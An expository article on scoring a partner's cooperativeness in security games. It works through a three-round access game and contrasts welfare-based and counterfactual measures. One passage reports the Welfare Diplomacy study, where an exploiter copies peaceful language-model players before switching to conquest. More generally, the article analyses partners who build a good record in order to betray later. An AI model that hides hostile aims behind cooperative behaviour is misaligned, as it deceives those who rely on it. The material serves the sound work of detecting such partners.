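# Judging an adversary's cooperativeness: outcome-based and counterfactual measures in security games

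## What is being judged, and in what kind of game

A security game is a mathematical model in which one agent, the defender, protects something that at least one other agent may want to attack. The analyst writes down what each agent can do and what each gains or loses by it, then works out where a limited number of guards, sensors or inspections would do the most good. According to the *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025), the most common form in practice is the Stackelberg security game, in which the defender first commits to a plan, such as a randomised patrol, and the attacker reacts to it. The survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018) calls this model "immensely influential" in security research.

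Many such models assume that the opponent is hostile. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), for example, the defender does not have to judge whether the intruder means well. The intruder advances through a computer network toward a critical asset whenever the defender is inactive. The defender intervenes at random moments to disrupt the advance, and the game ends when the intruder reaches the asset. In one version, the intruder knows the defender's strategy perfectly and computes the best reply to it.

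A company that exchanges threat reports with another company, or lets a contractor's software onto its servers, does not know the motives of that other party, here called the partner. The partner has behaved well so far, and the defender wants to know how cooperative it is to decide how much further to trust it. Past good behaviour is some evidence of cooperativeness, but a partner planning an attack also has reason to behave well until attacking would benefit it.

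### Games that run over several steps

Because the good behaviour and the attack may come at different times, the model has to cover more than one step. The usual tool is the stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953). As *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* describes it, the game is in one of a finite number of states at each step, and each player chooses a move. The state and the moves together determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. In the network game, the state would include the intruder's position.

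A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it can meet. For example, "Advance while the defender is away, otherwise lie low" is a policy for the intruder. If the rule involves chance, it gives each available action a probability. Policies are hard to judge because they also cover situations that never come up, while the defender sees only actions, which many different policies could produce.

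If every agent but one keeps to a fixed policy, the others become part of the environment, and the remaining agent faces a Markov decision process, which is the one-agent case of a stochastic game. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the best policy in this problem is the agent's best response to the policies of the others. The intruder who knows the defender's strategy is in this position. The reduction fails if the others are revising their policies at the same time, because the agent's problem then keeps changing while it tries to solve it.

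An agent's payoff in a stochastic game depends on the combination of all the agents' policies. Garrido-Merchán works through a two-state zero-sum game in which the first player gets 6.711 against a certain fixed opponent. It can guarantee itself at most 4.737 against an opponent playing optimally, so the extra 1.974 comes from the fixed opponent's weak play. A defender that has done well alongside a partner should likewise be unsure how much credit the partner deserves, since the good result may come from the defender's own precautions.

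### The access game

The access game is a three-round example, small enough to work out by hand. In rounds 1 and 2, the partner either shares threat data with the defender or withholds it. Sharing gives the partner a payoff of -1 and the defender a payoff of 3, while withholding gives both 0.

A partner that shared in both earlier rounds gets access to the defender's system in round 3, where it has four options. It can share again, which gives it −1 and the defender +3, or withhold, which gives both 0. It can also steal, which gives it +6 and the defender −10, or destroy, which gives it 0 and the defender −20. A partner that withheld even once gets no access, and both sides get 0 in round 3.

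The defender makes no choices in this game, because access follows automatically from two rounds of sharing. The partner therefore faces a Markov decision process. Play can go only seven ways: four after two rounds of sharing, and three without access (sharing in round 1 only, in round 2 only, or never).

| Partner | Its moves | Defender's payoff | Partner's own payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
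| Honest partner | share, share, share | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Thief | share, share, steal | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Saboteur | share, share, destroy | −14 | −2 | −16 |
| Withholder | withhold throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thief's row, for instance, comes from 3 + 3 − 10 for the defender and −1 − 1 + 6 for the thief.

After two rounds, the honest partner, the thief and the saboteur have identical records. Each has shared twice, losing 2 and giving the defender 6. Game theorists call it pooling when agents with different motives behave alike, so that their behaviour does not reveal which is which. Any score computed from those two rounds alone must be the same for all three. The withholder has the worst record of the four at that point, but only it and the honest partner will do no harm.

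The three sharers differ in their type, meaning an agent's private payoffs or motives. The numbers in the table are material gains and losses, which are the same for anyone who makes those moves and do not include what the partner cares about. An honest partner that gives up 3 to bring the defender 9 presumably values the defender's gain or its own good conduct, while a saboteur that gives up 2 to do damage wants the damage.

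A game with types of this kind is a Bayesian game, in which each agent knows its own type but has only probabilities for the other agents' types. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a firm faces a new competitor and cannot tell whether it is strong or weak. With his payoffs, and with both types entering the market, the firm should tolerate the newcomer if the probability that it is strong is 0.6, and fight if that probability is below one third. The newcomer acts the same way in both cases, so the difference in the firm's response comes from its prior belief.

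Security models already allow for different types of attacker. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), which deals with where to place decoy machines in a network, describes games with a prior distribution over these types. To judge a partner, the defender must also include at least one type that does not want to attack.

Welfare is a stated summary of the payoffs of those whose interests count. The last column of the table uses the simplest summary, the sum, which leaves out how the payoffs are divided. In one of Garrido-Merchán's games, every outcome gives 9 to one player and nothing to the other, so the sum is 9 whatever they do. The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which a score counts consequences. Counting from the start, the thief has raised the defender's payoff by 6 over a horizon of two rounds but lowered it by 4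 over a horizon of three.

### What "cooperative" can mean

Even somebody who has watched all three rounds could hesitate over which partners cooperated, and when. Researchers use the word in several senses.

In the loosest sense, cooperation is any behaviour that benefits another. In *Social semantics* (2007), a review of terms in evolutionary biology, West, Griffin and Gardner find this too broad, since it seems pointless to call an elephant cooperative for producing dung that is useful to dung beetles. They reserve the word for behaviour that natural selection favours at least partly because it benefits the recipient. Two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste both benefit, but they do not cooperate in this sense. If one evolved to produce more waste because feeding the other brought a return, that would be cooperation.

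The distinction carries over to security if choice or design replaces natural selection. A firm that publishes threat data for its own customers also helps any defender who happens to read it, much as the elephant helps the beetle. The thief is harder to classify. It shares useful data to gain access, so the benefit to the defender is part of its reason for sharing, and its first two moves could fairly be called "cooperation" even on the stricter definition. West and colleagues admit that it may be hard to tell whether a behaviour qualifies when both sides gain.

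They insist on counting costs and benefits over a lifetime, so help that costs something now but brings a larger return later is mutual benefit. They therefore hold that "reciprocal altruism", the trading of favours over time, is not altruism. They base this on the biologist W. D. Hamilton's classification of behaviour by its effects on the actor and the recipient. Altruism costs the actor and benefits the recipient, selfishness does the reverse, and spite costs both.

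The access game fits this scheme if payoffs represent offspring and the three rounds represent a lifetime. The honest partner is altruistic (−3 for itself, +9 for the defender), the thief is selfish (+4, −4) and the saboteur is spiteful (−2, −14). After round 2, however, all three have totals of −2 for themselves and +6 for the defender, so a count that ended there would classify them all as altruistic.

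Philosophers have looked more to intention. Tuomela's *What Is Cooperation?* (1993) concentrates on cooperation as joint action, in which the participants have agreed, openly or tacitly, to do something together, and each intends to do their part as part of it. Agents who have the same goal but no joint intention are engaged only in what he calls coaction, and he puts many players of the prisoner's dilemma in this category. In that game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Two players can both choose the move labelled "cooperate" without doing anything together.

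Tuomela also separates the kind of activity from the attitude people bring to it. Carrying a table upstairs is a cooperative kind of action, because each carrier gains when the other carries well. Chess is a noncooperative kind, because helping the opponent play well hurts one's own chances. People can do either kind with or without a cooperative attitude. Those with the attitude do their part willingly, take on a reasonable share of any extra work, and are ready to give help that isn't required, as long as the benefit exceeds the burden, while those without it contribute as little as they can. The attitude doesn't depend on kindness, and even a person coerced into a business venture can cooperate fully if he then takes part willingly. Tuomela's later *Cooperation as Joint Action* (2011) distinguishes cooperation for the sake of individual goals, which may be shared, from cooperation in which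 people act together as a "we".

If the thief never meant to take part in a joint defence, on this account it was not cooperating even in round 1, when it did the same as the honest partner. Judging by intention therefore distinguishes the two earlier than any payoff can. But intention is also what the defender is least able to observe, and the access game gives a willing partner no chance to show its attitude by doing favours it doesn't have to do.

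Tuomela notes that game theorists use "cooperative" in yet another sense, for games in which the players may communicate and make agreements. This sense describes the rules rather than the players, so a thief can take part in a cooperative game.

A cooperativeness score means little unless whoever defines it states whether it measures the benefit to others, the reason for that benefit, or a shared intention. Payoffs can establish how much others benefited, but they give at best indirect evidence of the reason or of a shared intention.

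### Two families of measure

An outcome measure is a score computed only from the payoffs that resulted. In the access game, the defender can pick a column of the table and read the score from it. By the defender's own payoff, the honest partner scores 9 and the saboteur −14. Much of the measure's appeal is that it requires no theory of the partner's motives and no model of what else might have happened. Designers of AI systems that work in teams with people rely heavily on it. Bhambri, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) object that leading methods in that field use task reward as their sole metric and ignore how the two agents work with each other. They propose measuring how much the agents rely on each other's actions to achieve the shared goal.

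A counterfactual measure takes what resulted and subtracts what would have resulted if the partner had followed some other policy, called the comparison policy or baseline. With the withholder as the baseline, the scores in the access game equal the payoffs in the table, since the withholder's entries are all 0. A baseline with different payoffs would change the scores. Barnett, Wantlin and Adams use a self-interested actor as the baseline in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (2026), where they complain that researchers often take an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" approach to cooperativeness.

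People also seem to judge help partly by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue that judgements of whether someone helped depend on at least the person's intention and the difference the action made. For example, someone who holds open a door that was never going to close intends to help but doesn't change the outcome.

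The difference can be in something other than payoffs. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces the Intended Cooperation Value, which measures the causal effect of an agent's actions on its teammates' "instrumental empowerment". The analysis covers how an action changes the teammates' uncertainty about what to do and how well the agents' preferences align. Under this approach, a player who means to open a path for another gets credit even when the two choose simultaneously.

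To use any counterfactual measure, the defender needs more than a record of payoffs. Nobody observes what would have happened under the comparison policy, so the defender has to infer it from a model of the game, and errors in that model make the partner's score inaccurate.

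## Scoring a partner by the welfare that results, and where this misleads

An outcome measure needs only payoffs, so a defender can use it without seeing the partner's actions. A company can count the intrusions it suffered and the hours it saved without watching the other company's analysts at work. Results are also harder to fake than good intentions, because a partner can easily profess loyalty but has to deliver something to raise the defender's payoff. Welfare is also what the defender ultimately wants, so if the data are safe and the exchange is profitable, the defender may see little need for a theory of the partner's character.

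### Adding up the payoffs

Total welfare is the sum W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where uᵢ is the payoff of agent i. In the access game, this measure does not distinguish the thief from the withholder. W is 0 for both, because the thief's gain of 4 cancels the defender's loss of 4. A defender that does not count stolen goods as welfare can leave the partner's payoff out of the sum. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, in *When Selfish Meets Evil* (2006), leave out attackers' costs for the related reason that an attacker could otherwise lower the total just by hurting itself.

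Nash welfare multiplies the agents' gains instead of adding them: N = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ). Agent i's gain is its payoff uᵢ minus its "disagreement point" dᵢ, a reference payoff low enough that no gain is negative. For a given total, the product is largest when the gains are equal. Gains of 5 and 5 give a product of 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give 9.

This makes Nash welfare awkward for judging a generous partner. Suppose each side's reference payoff in the access game is the lowest it can get, −14 for the defender and −3 for the partner. The thief then scores 10 × 7 = 70 and the withholder 14 × 3 = 42. The saboteur scores 0, and so does the honest partner, because it gives away so much that it ends at its minimum. If the reference is −14 for both sides, the honest partner comes first with 253, ahead of the withholder (196), the thief (180) and the saboteur (0). The choice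 of reference point can therefore decide whether the thief outranks the honest partner.

A third quantity, the price of anarchy, measures how much welfare a group loses through self-interest. It depends on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Where the payoffs are costs, such as travel times, the formula is:

Price of anarchy = total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium ÷ lowest possible total cost

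In an example road network, 4,000 drivers go from Start to End every morning, through either town A or town B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B. A shortcut from A to B, which takes no time, lets a driver use both narrow roads and neither wide one.

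In equilibrium, every driver takes the shortcut. Each narrow road then carries 4,000 cars and takes 40 minutes, so the whole trip takes 80. No driver gains by switching to a wide road, because that would replace a 40-minute stretch with a 45-minute one. A planner could cut the average trip to about 64.7 minutes by sending 1,750 drivers along each of the ordinary routes and only 500 over the shortcut. The price of anarchy is 80 ÷ 64.7, or about 1.24.

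That number describes the network, not any particular driver. It can still help a defender interpret a bad result, because it measures how far welfare can fall when everyone is selfish but no one intends harm.

### Cooperating for as long as it pays

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, show how far an agent can get by watching nothing but its own payoffs. Their agent has two policies ready: a cooperative one, which aims at the highest total reward for both players, and a selfish one. It keeps a running average of its own reward per step and cooperates while that average stays above a threshold:

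T = (1 − α)C + αD

Here C is the average reward the agent would get if both players always cooperated, and D is what it would get by cooperating with a defector. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. If the average drops below T, the agent plays selfishly until it recovers. A partner can speed up the recovery by giving the agent extra reward, which the authors call "giving flowers to apologize".

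This rule has two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players earn the average reward of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's long-run average below T, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection, which is less than it would have earned by cooperating. The second guarantee holds because the agent eventually plays its selfish policy for good, and the two selfish policies form a Nash equilibrium, so the partner can do no better than to be selfish too.

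Both guarantees require reward ergodicity, which means that for every pair of policies, the long-run average reward is the same whatever state the game starts in. Early luck and damage therefore don't affect the average. This condition is hard to meet in a security game, because if a partner can permanently wipe the defender's servers, the average reward from any later point depends on whether it has already done so.

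Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the rule in a game called Fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on one side, where they are worth 1 point if caught, and swim across to become mature fish worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the other player. Even without seeing its partner's actions, the conditional cooperator kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped a defector from fully exploiting it.

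The second game was a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the best joint play is to bat the ball gently back and forth. Against a defector, an agent that always cooperated did 18.4 points worse than another defector would have, while the conditional cooperator did only 4.6 points worse. The conditional cooperator's partner did 3.3 points better by cooperating with it than by defecting. These results were about as good as those of a method that needs more computation because it observes each of the partner's moves and estimates that move's future consequences.

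The method performed worse when losses became rare and large. In a "risky" version of the game, each time a player scored a point, the opponent had a one-tenth chance of losing 20 points, so the expected loss was still 2. Over 1,000 time steps, the conditional cooperator scored 12.2 fewer points against a defector than another defector would have, and its partner now gained 5.7 points by defecting. With the forward-looking method, which responds to the move without waiting for the damage, the shortfall was 3.1. Serious attacks on computer systems resemble the risky version more than the ordinary one, because a defender may go years without a loss and then have a very large one.

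Peysakhovich and Lerer also acknowledge that their rule gives no general guarantee against an adversary trying to destroy value. The rule deters cheating by threatening a low payoff, but the saboteur in the access game already accepts a loss of 2 to cause damage.

### A good record before the attack

Welfare can also be used to score AI systems. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete to capture territories called supply centres. In the adapted game, a player earns points each year equal to the supply centres it holds minus the military units it keeps, so disarming raises a player's score but leaves it open to invasion. The researchers had language models play ten-year games against copies of themselves and scored each group by its Nash welfare, with all disagreement points set to zero.

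GPT-4 scored highest, while many of the other models did no better than random play. The researchers then put an exploiter among the GPT-4 players. It behaved exactly as they did until the other players were down to ten units or three years had passed, then switched to a policy trained for conquest. Near the end it disarmed again to collect its points. A single exploiter was able to profit at the others' expense. The language models failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had started attacking.

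The evidence is thin, with five games for each model and one for each set of exploiters, and the models date from 2023, so the scores no longer describe leading systems. But the measure would have the same problem with any model, because high Nash welfare among copies of one peaceful player shows little about what happens when a different player joins the game. Later researchers have tried to examine what produces the total welfare. Lewis Hammond, a co-author, went on to help separate agents' motives from their competence, and Barnett and colleagues used their self-interested baseline.

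The thief and the saboteur use the exploiter's trick in the access game. After two rounds, a defender using Peysakhovich and Lerer's rule would be satisfied with either of them, because its average is 3 per round, the most it can get from sharing, and the threshold is below 3 for any degree of leniency. After a theft, the average falls to −1.33 and the defender stops cooperating, but by then the partner has already taken what it wanted.

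Waiting longer before granting access would give the defender a longer record, but a patient thief could keep sharing throughout that time too. Reputation scores have the same weakness because they base trust on past results.

### Skill and will

Low welfare does not necessarily mean that a partner had bad intentions. The defender ends up with 6 when a thief gets access but fails to steal anything, so that nothing happens in round 3, and also when an honest partner's third report gets lost on the way.

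Sourbut, Hammond and Wood try to separate the two explanations in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). In a delegation game, several people (the principals) each hand their decisions to a machine (the agent), and the machines then interact. For example, two self-driving cars may choose between a motorway and a coastal road for their passengers. A car may take the motorway against its passenger's wishes because it was built to prioritise speed, or it may take the wrong road because it plans badly. Even if both cars serve their passengers faithfully, they may pick the same road and hold each other up.

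The paper therefore uses four measures. Two measure alignment, meaning how similar preferences are, one between each agent and its own principal and the other among the agents. The other two measure capability, one for each agent alone and one for the group. An agent's own capability is the share of the attainable range it achieves, where 0 is the worst response it could make to the others' behaviour and 1 is the best.

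Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the principals' welfare can fall short of its maximum. The limit shrinks as the agents become better aligned with their principals and more capable. They also show that no single measure is enough to guarantee high welfare. Agents that are perfectly aligned with their principals and individually perfect at pursuing their goals can still reach an equilibrium with almost the worst possible welfare. In simulations with small random games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures when the other three stayed at 0.9.

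A defender that sees only a low total cannot tell which of the four factors caused it. With more data, it can estimate alignment fairly well, according to the paper's simulations. Capability is much harder to estimate because the defender must know what better and worse choices would have brought, and an agent of fixed ability may never be seen making them.

The defender also has to know what a partner wants before it can measure the partner's skill. In the access game, the partner's material payoff can range from −3 to 4. If the defender assumed that this payoff was each partner's goal, it would give the honest partner a capability of 0, as if that partner could not have played worse, and the thief a capability of 1.

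### Good results with little cooperation

A team can also do well because one member does all the work. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) studies this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups for a shared reward. In one of the two kitchens used, the layout forces the cooks to pass things to each other. In the other, either cook can make soup alone, though passing onions across the counter is quicker.

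To measure cooperation separately from reward, the researchers counted what they call constructive interdependencies, in which one player's action creates a condition that the other's action needs. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The onion has to end up in a delivered soup, and passing it back and forth doesn't count. The study recruited 36 people to play with AI agents trained by four leading methods.

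| Training method | Reward, cooperation optional | Interdependencies, optional | Reward, cooperation required | Interdependencies, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 56.87 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50 | 0.92 | 44.1 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 60.55 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 35.34 | 7.06 |

Reward correlated strongly with cooperation where cooperation was required (0.81), but only weakly where it was optional (0.19). The COLE agents earned more in the kitchen where cooperation was optional than in the one that required it, while cooperating about a sixth as much. People kept trying to start handovers in the optional-cooperation kitchen, but the agents ignored 70 to 98 percent of these attempts, depending on the method. Reward also failed to reflect cooperation when identical agents were paired. In the same kitchen, COLE and HSP pairs both earned 120, but COLE pairs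 had 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP pairs had 1.82.

A cook who works quickly alone and keeps out of the other's way may be a good colleague despite a low count, because the measure doesn't include that kind of help. But a defender deciding whether to rely on a partner needs to know whether the partner contributed to the good result or was merely present.

### Keeping promises that cost nothing

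Downs, Rocke and Barsoom examined a similar problem with treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states mostly comply with their treaties, even where nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his co-authors replied that many treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger enforcement, and a good record under shallow treaties doesn't show that states would comply with deep ones.

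In an extreme case from the access game, all four partners, including the thief, would perfectly obey a rule against stealing in rounds 1 and 2, because none of them has access yet.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that when states break treaties, the cause is often ambiguous wording or a lack of capacity rather than a decision to cheat. It also argues that negotiating a treaty can change what a state sees as its interests. If so, a state may be doing what it wants, but want it because of the treaty, which makes it hard to say what the state would have done without one.

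Others tried to settle the matter with data. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons found that states which had formally promised the International Monetary Fund to keep certain payments free of restrictions tended to do so. Von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the states willing to make the promise were largely those already inclined to keep it. Simmons and Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) by comparing signatories with similar states that had not signed, and still found an effect. Both sides accepted that measuring the promise's effect required an estimate of what the same states would have done without it, not just the compliance rate.

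### When malice makes things better

The objections so far concern partners who look better than they are because they are biding their time, letting others do the work or promising only what is easy. A malicious agent can also raise welfare through an act it intends as an attack.

Moscibroda and colleagues studied attackers in a grid of networked computers. The owner of each computer either pays 1 for antivirus software or risks a loss of L. A virus then starts at a random machine and spreads to every unprotected machine connected to it. The attackers claim to have installed the software but have not, so their machines connect groups of computers that seemed separate.

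The authors define the price of malice by dividing two ratios. The upper one is the price of anarchy with b attackers present, and the lower one is the ordinary price of anarchy:

Price of malice = price of anarchy with b attackers ÷ price of anarchy with none

A value above 1 means that attackers make things worse. If the selfish owners do not know that there are any attackers, and b is small compared with L, the price grows in proportion to 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL), where s is the number of selfish owners. If the owners instead know how many attackers there are, but not where, and each prepares for the worst case, more of them may install the software. This also protects their neighbours, so the total cost can fall below what it would be with no attackers. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the "Fear Factor", and their bounds limit the improvement in this game to a factor of about 27.

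Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, point out that the two ratios in this definition may come from different worst cases. They prefer to take a single road network and compare it with itself. Their malicious player controls a small fraction ε of the traffic and wants to delay everyone else as much as possible. The price of malice is then the relative change in the other drivers' delay for each unit of malicious traffic, as ε goes to zero:

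Price of malice = (delay with malicious fraction ε − delay without) ÷ (ε × delay without)

The price of malice can be high, for instance when malicious traffic can weave through many parallel roads and slow them all. It can also be negative, which Babaioff and colleagues call a "windfall of malice". In one network they construct, it is −d/9, where d describes how steeply delays rise with traffic. With d = 9, handing 1 percent of the traffic to the malicious player shortens everyone else's trip by roughly 1 percent. The malicious player clogs every road it can, which drives the others onto routes where they delay each other less.

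Even the possibility of malice may improve welfare. In the games of Gairing's *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008), each player has some probability of being malicious, and the others do not know who is. One of these games has a particularly bad equilibrium when everybody is known to be selfish, but a selfish player has reason to deviate from it if there is any chance of malice. A mediator who recommends a route to each player may not provide the same benefit without malice. *Fear in Mediation* shows that in the congestion games of Babaioff and colleagues, no mediator can improve on the best equilibrium.

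The network with 4,000 drivers has a simpler windfall, known as Braess's paradox. Suppose a saboteur closes the shortcut, hoping to cause chaos. The drivers now divide evenly between the two remaining routes. Each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, each wide road takes 45, and every trip drops from 80 minutes to 65. The saboteur has to close the road to produce this gain, but Babaioff and colleagues' malicious player can only choose where to drive. In this network it would take the shortcut like everybody else and change nothing.

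The saboteur scores highly on any outcome measure that counts travel time, and also on a counterfactual measure of effects. If it had not acted, trips would have taken 80 minutes, so its score is 15 minutes for each driver, or 1,000 hours every morning. But the saboteur intended to make trips longer and was wrong about traffic. A defender that trusted it with another road because of that score would be relying on it to make the same mistake again.

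## Computing a score against a self-interested stand-in

The saboteur that closed the shortcut scored high because the result was compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Barnett and colleagues instead define cooperation by comparing the outcome with the one a self-interested actor would have brought about in similar circumstances. Under this definition, a partner cooperates to the extent that it leaves others better off than a purely selfish agent would have in its place.

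Barnett and colleagues presented the measure in October 2025 at GameSec, a conference on game theory and AI for security, and described it as "counterfactually contrastive, contextual, and customizable". It is contextual because it takes the other agents' behaviour as given, and customisable because the analyst sets a time horizon, as a number of steps, and a spatial horizon. The access game has no map, so its closest equivalent to a spatial horizon is the choice of whose payoffs count. They apply the measure to a range of behaviours in social dilemmas, where individual and group interests conflict, and in predator-prey pursuit games.

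### The procedure

The definition comes down to a subtraction. The following formula is a reconstruction from the verbal definition, so the authors' own notation may differ:

Score = W(p, o) − W(s, o)

Here p is the partner's policy, s is the policy of the self-interested stand-in, and o stands for the policies of all the other agents. W is the expected welfare of those who count, added up from a given starting state to the horizon. The calculation has four steps:

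1. Hold the policies of all the other agents fixed.
2. Find the policy that would earn the judged agent the most for itself within the horizon. This policy is the stand-in.
3. Starting from the same state, work out the welfare under the partner's policy and under the stand-in's.
4. Subtract the stand-in's figure from the partner's.

The analyst needs two different payoffs here. The stand-in maximises only the judged agent's own payoff, but the subtraction uses welfare.

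Once the other agents' policies are fixed, the probability of each of their moves is known in every state, so the game reduces to a Markov decision process. Averaging over those moves gives the expected payoff and next-state probabilities for each of the judged agent's actions. The analyst can then solve the problem backwards from the last round. Barnett and colleagues call their measure simple to compute because it only requires solving this one-agent problem.

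In the access game, the only policy to hold fixed is the defender's rule of granting access after two rounds of sharing. A partner with access in round 3 does best by stealing, which gains it 6. In round 2, a partner that has already shared once can share again, losing 1, and then steal, for a total of 5, or it can withhold and gain nothing more. In round 1, the plan of sharing twice and then stealing is worth 4, while withholding is worth 0. The stand-in therefore shares twice and then steals, as the thief does, and leaves the defender with −4.

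### Scores in the access game

Subtracting −4 from each partner's result for the defender gives the scores in the second column. The other columns show those scores split by round, or recalculated with a different horizon or definition of welfare.

| Partner | Defender's payoff, three rounds | The same, round by round | Defender's payoff, two rounds | Summed payoffs, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
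| Honest partner | 13 | 0, 0, 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Thief | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Saboteur | −10 | 0, 0, −10 | 6 | −16 |
| Withholder | 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of zero means that the partner was exactly as good for the defender as a selfish agent would have been, whereas a raw payoff of zero has no special significance. The thief scores zero because it is the selfish agent. The saboteur scores below zero because it did more damage than a selfish agent would have, so the measure distinguishes spite from greed.

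The split by round shows when each partner earned its score. Let V be the payoff that the defender would still receive if the stand-in took over at that point. At the start, V is −4. After one round of sharing it is −7, because the stand-in would share once more and then steal, and after two rounds it is −10. Once the partner has withheld, V is 0, because the stand-in can no longer get access and has no reason to share. The score for a single round is then:

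Round score = defender's payoff in the round + V after the round − V before the round

For the honest partner, this gives 3 − 7 + 4 = 0 in round 1, 3 − 10 + 7 = 0 in round 2 and 3 + 0 + 10 = 13 in round 3. The withholder gets 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 in round 1, when it gives up its chance of access, and 0 afterwards.

These scores always add up to the overall score. The V after one round is also the V before the next, so it is added once and subtracted once, and cancels. The V after the last round is zero because no payoffs remain. The sum is therefore the difference between the payoffs actually received and the V at the start, which is the overall score. This holds for any stochastic game with a finite horizon and any fixed comparison policy, since the argument doesn't depend on anything specific to the access game.

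The honest partner gets no credit for the first two times it shares, although each lowered its own payoff by 1 and raised the defender's by 3, because the thief would have done the same. Its credit comes in round 3, the first round in which honesty and self-interest require different moves.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, a round's score reflects luck as well as choice. Suppose that a theft succeeds only four times in five and that nobody loses anything when it fails. Stealing is still the stand-in's best plan, and the defender's expected loss from it is 8. In round 3, a thief that fails then scores 8 and one that succeeds scores −2, though both did what the stand-in would have done. Weighted by their probabilities, the two scores average zero. An analyst who knows that the partner tried to steal can use the expected loss instead of the actual one and give the thief 0 either way.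 An analyst who sees only that nothing happened cannot tell a failed thief from a partner that had access and left the data alone.

### Changing the horizon or the welfare

If the horizon is two rounds, the stand-in withholds, because sharing would lower its payoff by 1 each time and the horizon ends before it could gain from a theft. The honest partner, the thief and the saboteur each shared twice, so each gave the defender 6 more than the stand-in would have. If the horizon extends to round 3, the same two acts of sharing score zero, because the stand-in would also share to set up the theft.

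An analyst could also let the stand-in plan for three rounds but count welfare over only two. The stand-in would then share twice, each of the three sharers would score 0, and the withholder would score −6. The analyst therefore has to state both how many rounds the stand-in plans for and how many rounds of welfare are counted.

When the score uses summed payoffs, the stand-in still maximises only its own payoff, so it still steals. Over the three rounds, it gains 4 and the defender loses 4, so the baseline is 0 and every score equals the plain sum of payoffs. The withholder no longer gets credit for leaving the defender unharmed, because the profit it passed up cancels out the loss the defender avoided.

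The analyst must also decide what the stand-in does when it is indifferent. If theft were impossible, for example, a partner with access would get 0 from either withholding or destroying. The honest partner's score for round 3 would then be 3 if the stand-in withheld and 23 if it destroyed. The honest partner's total would be 9 either way, because a stand-in starting from round 1 would never pay for access.

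### Credit for doing nothing

The withholder gave the defender nothing, so its whole score of 4 comes from the harm the stand-in would have done. If a theft cost the defender 100 instead of 10, the withholder would score 94 for the same inaction, as would a partner whose computers were switched off throughout. That is far above the 13 that the honest partner earns in the original game, so scores from different games are not directly comparable.

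However, cooperation can also require restraint. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples. Apples grow faster in a patch when more of them remain, but once an agent takes the last one, nothing grows there again. Agents trained only for their own reward typically take the last apple, while agents that also receive a share of the others' rewards show more restraint. A measure that did not count restraint as cooperation would miss the cooperation in this game. The withholder in the access game also gave up a possible profit of 4.

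That defence works only if the withholder knew of the opportunity and declined it. Wu and colleagues see two factors in judgements of help, intention and the difference made, and Barnett and colleagues' score captures only the second. The withholder's 4 is therefore weaker evidence of goodwill than of how much safer the defender was with the withholder instead of a selfish partner. Using a comparison policy that does nothing would give the withholder a score of 0, but that policy has its own problems.

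### If the others had reacted differently

The other agents' policies stay fixed, but their moves can change, because a policy includes reactions and the stand-in has to face them. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the opponent plays tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each round counts 0.6 times as much as the one before.

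To treat this as a Markov decision process, the analyst has to include the opponent's memory in the state, which here means recording tit-for-tat's next move. The best reply is to alternate, defecting when the opponent is about to cooperate and cooperating when it is about to defect. This earns 7.81, compared with 7.5 for constant cooperation. The tit-for-tat player gets 4.69 against a partner that alternates and 7.5 against one that always cooperates. A partner that always cooperates therefore scores about 2.81, the difference between those two payoffs.

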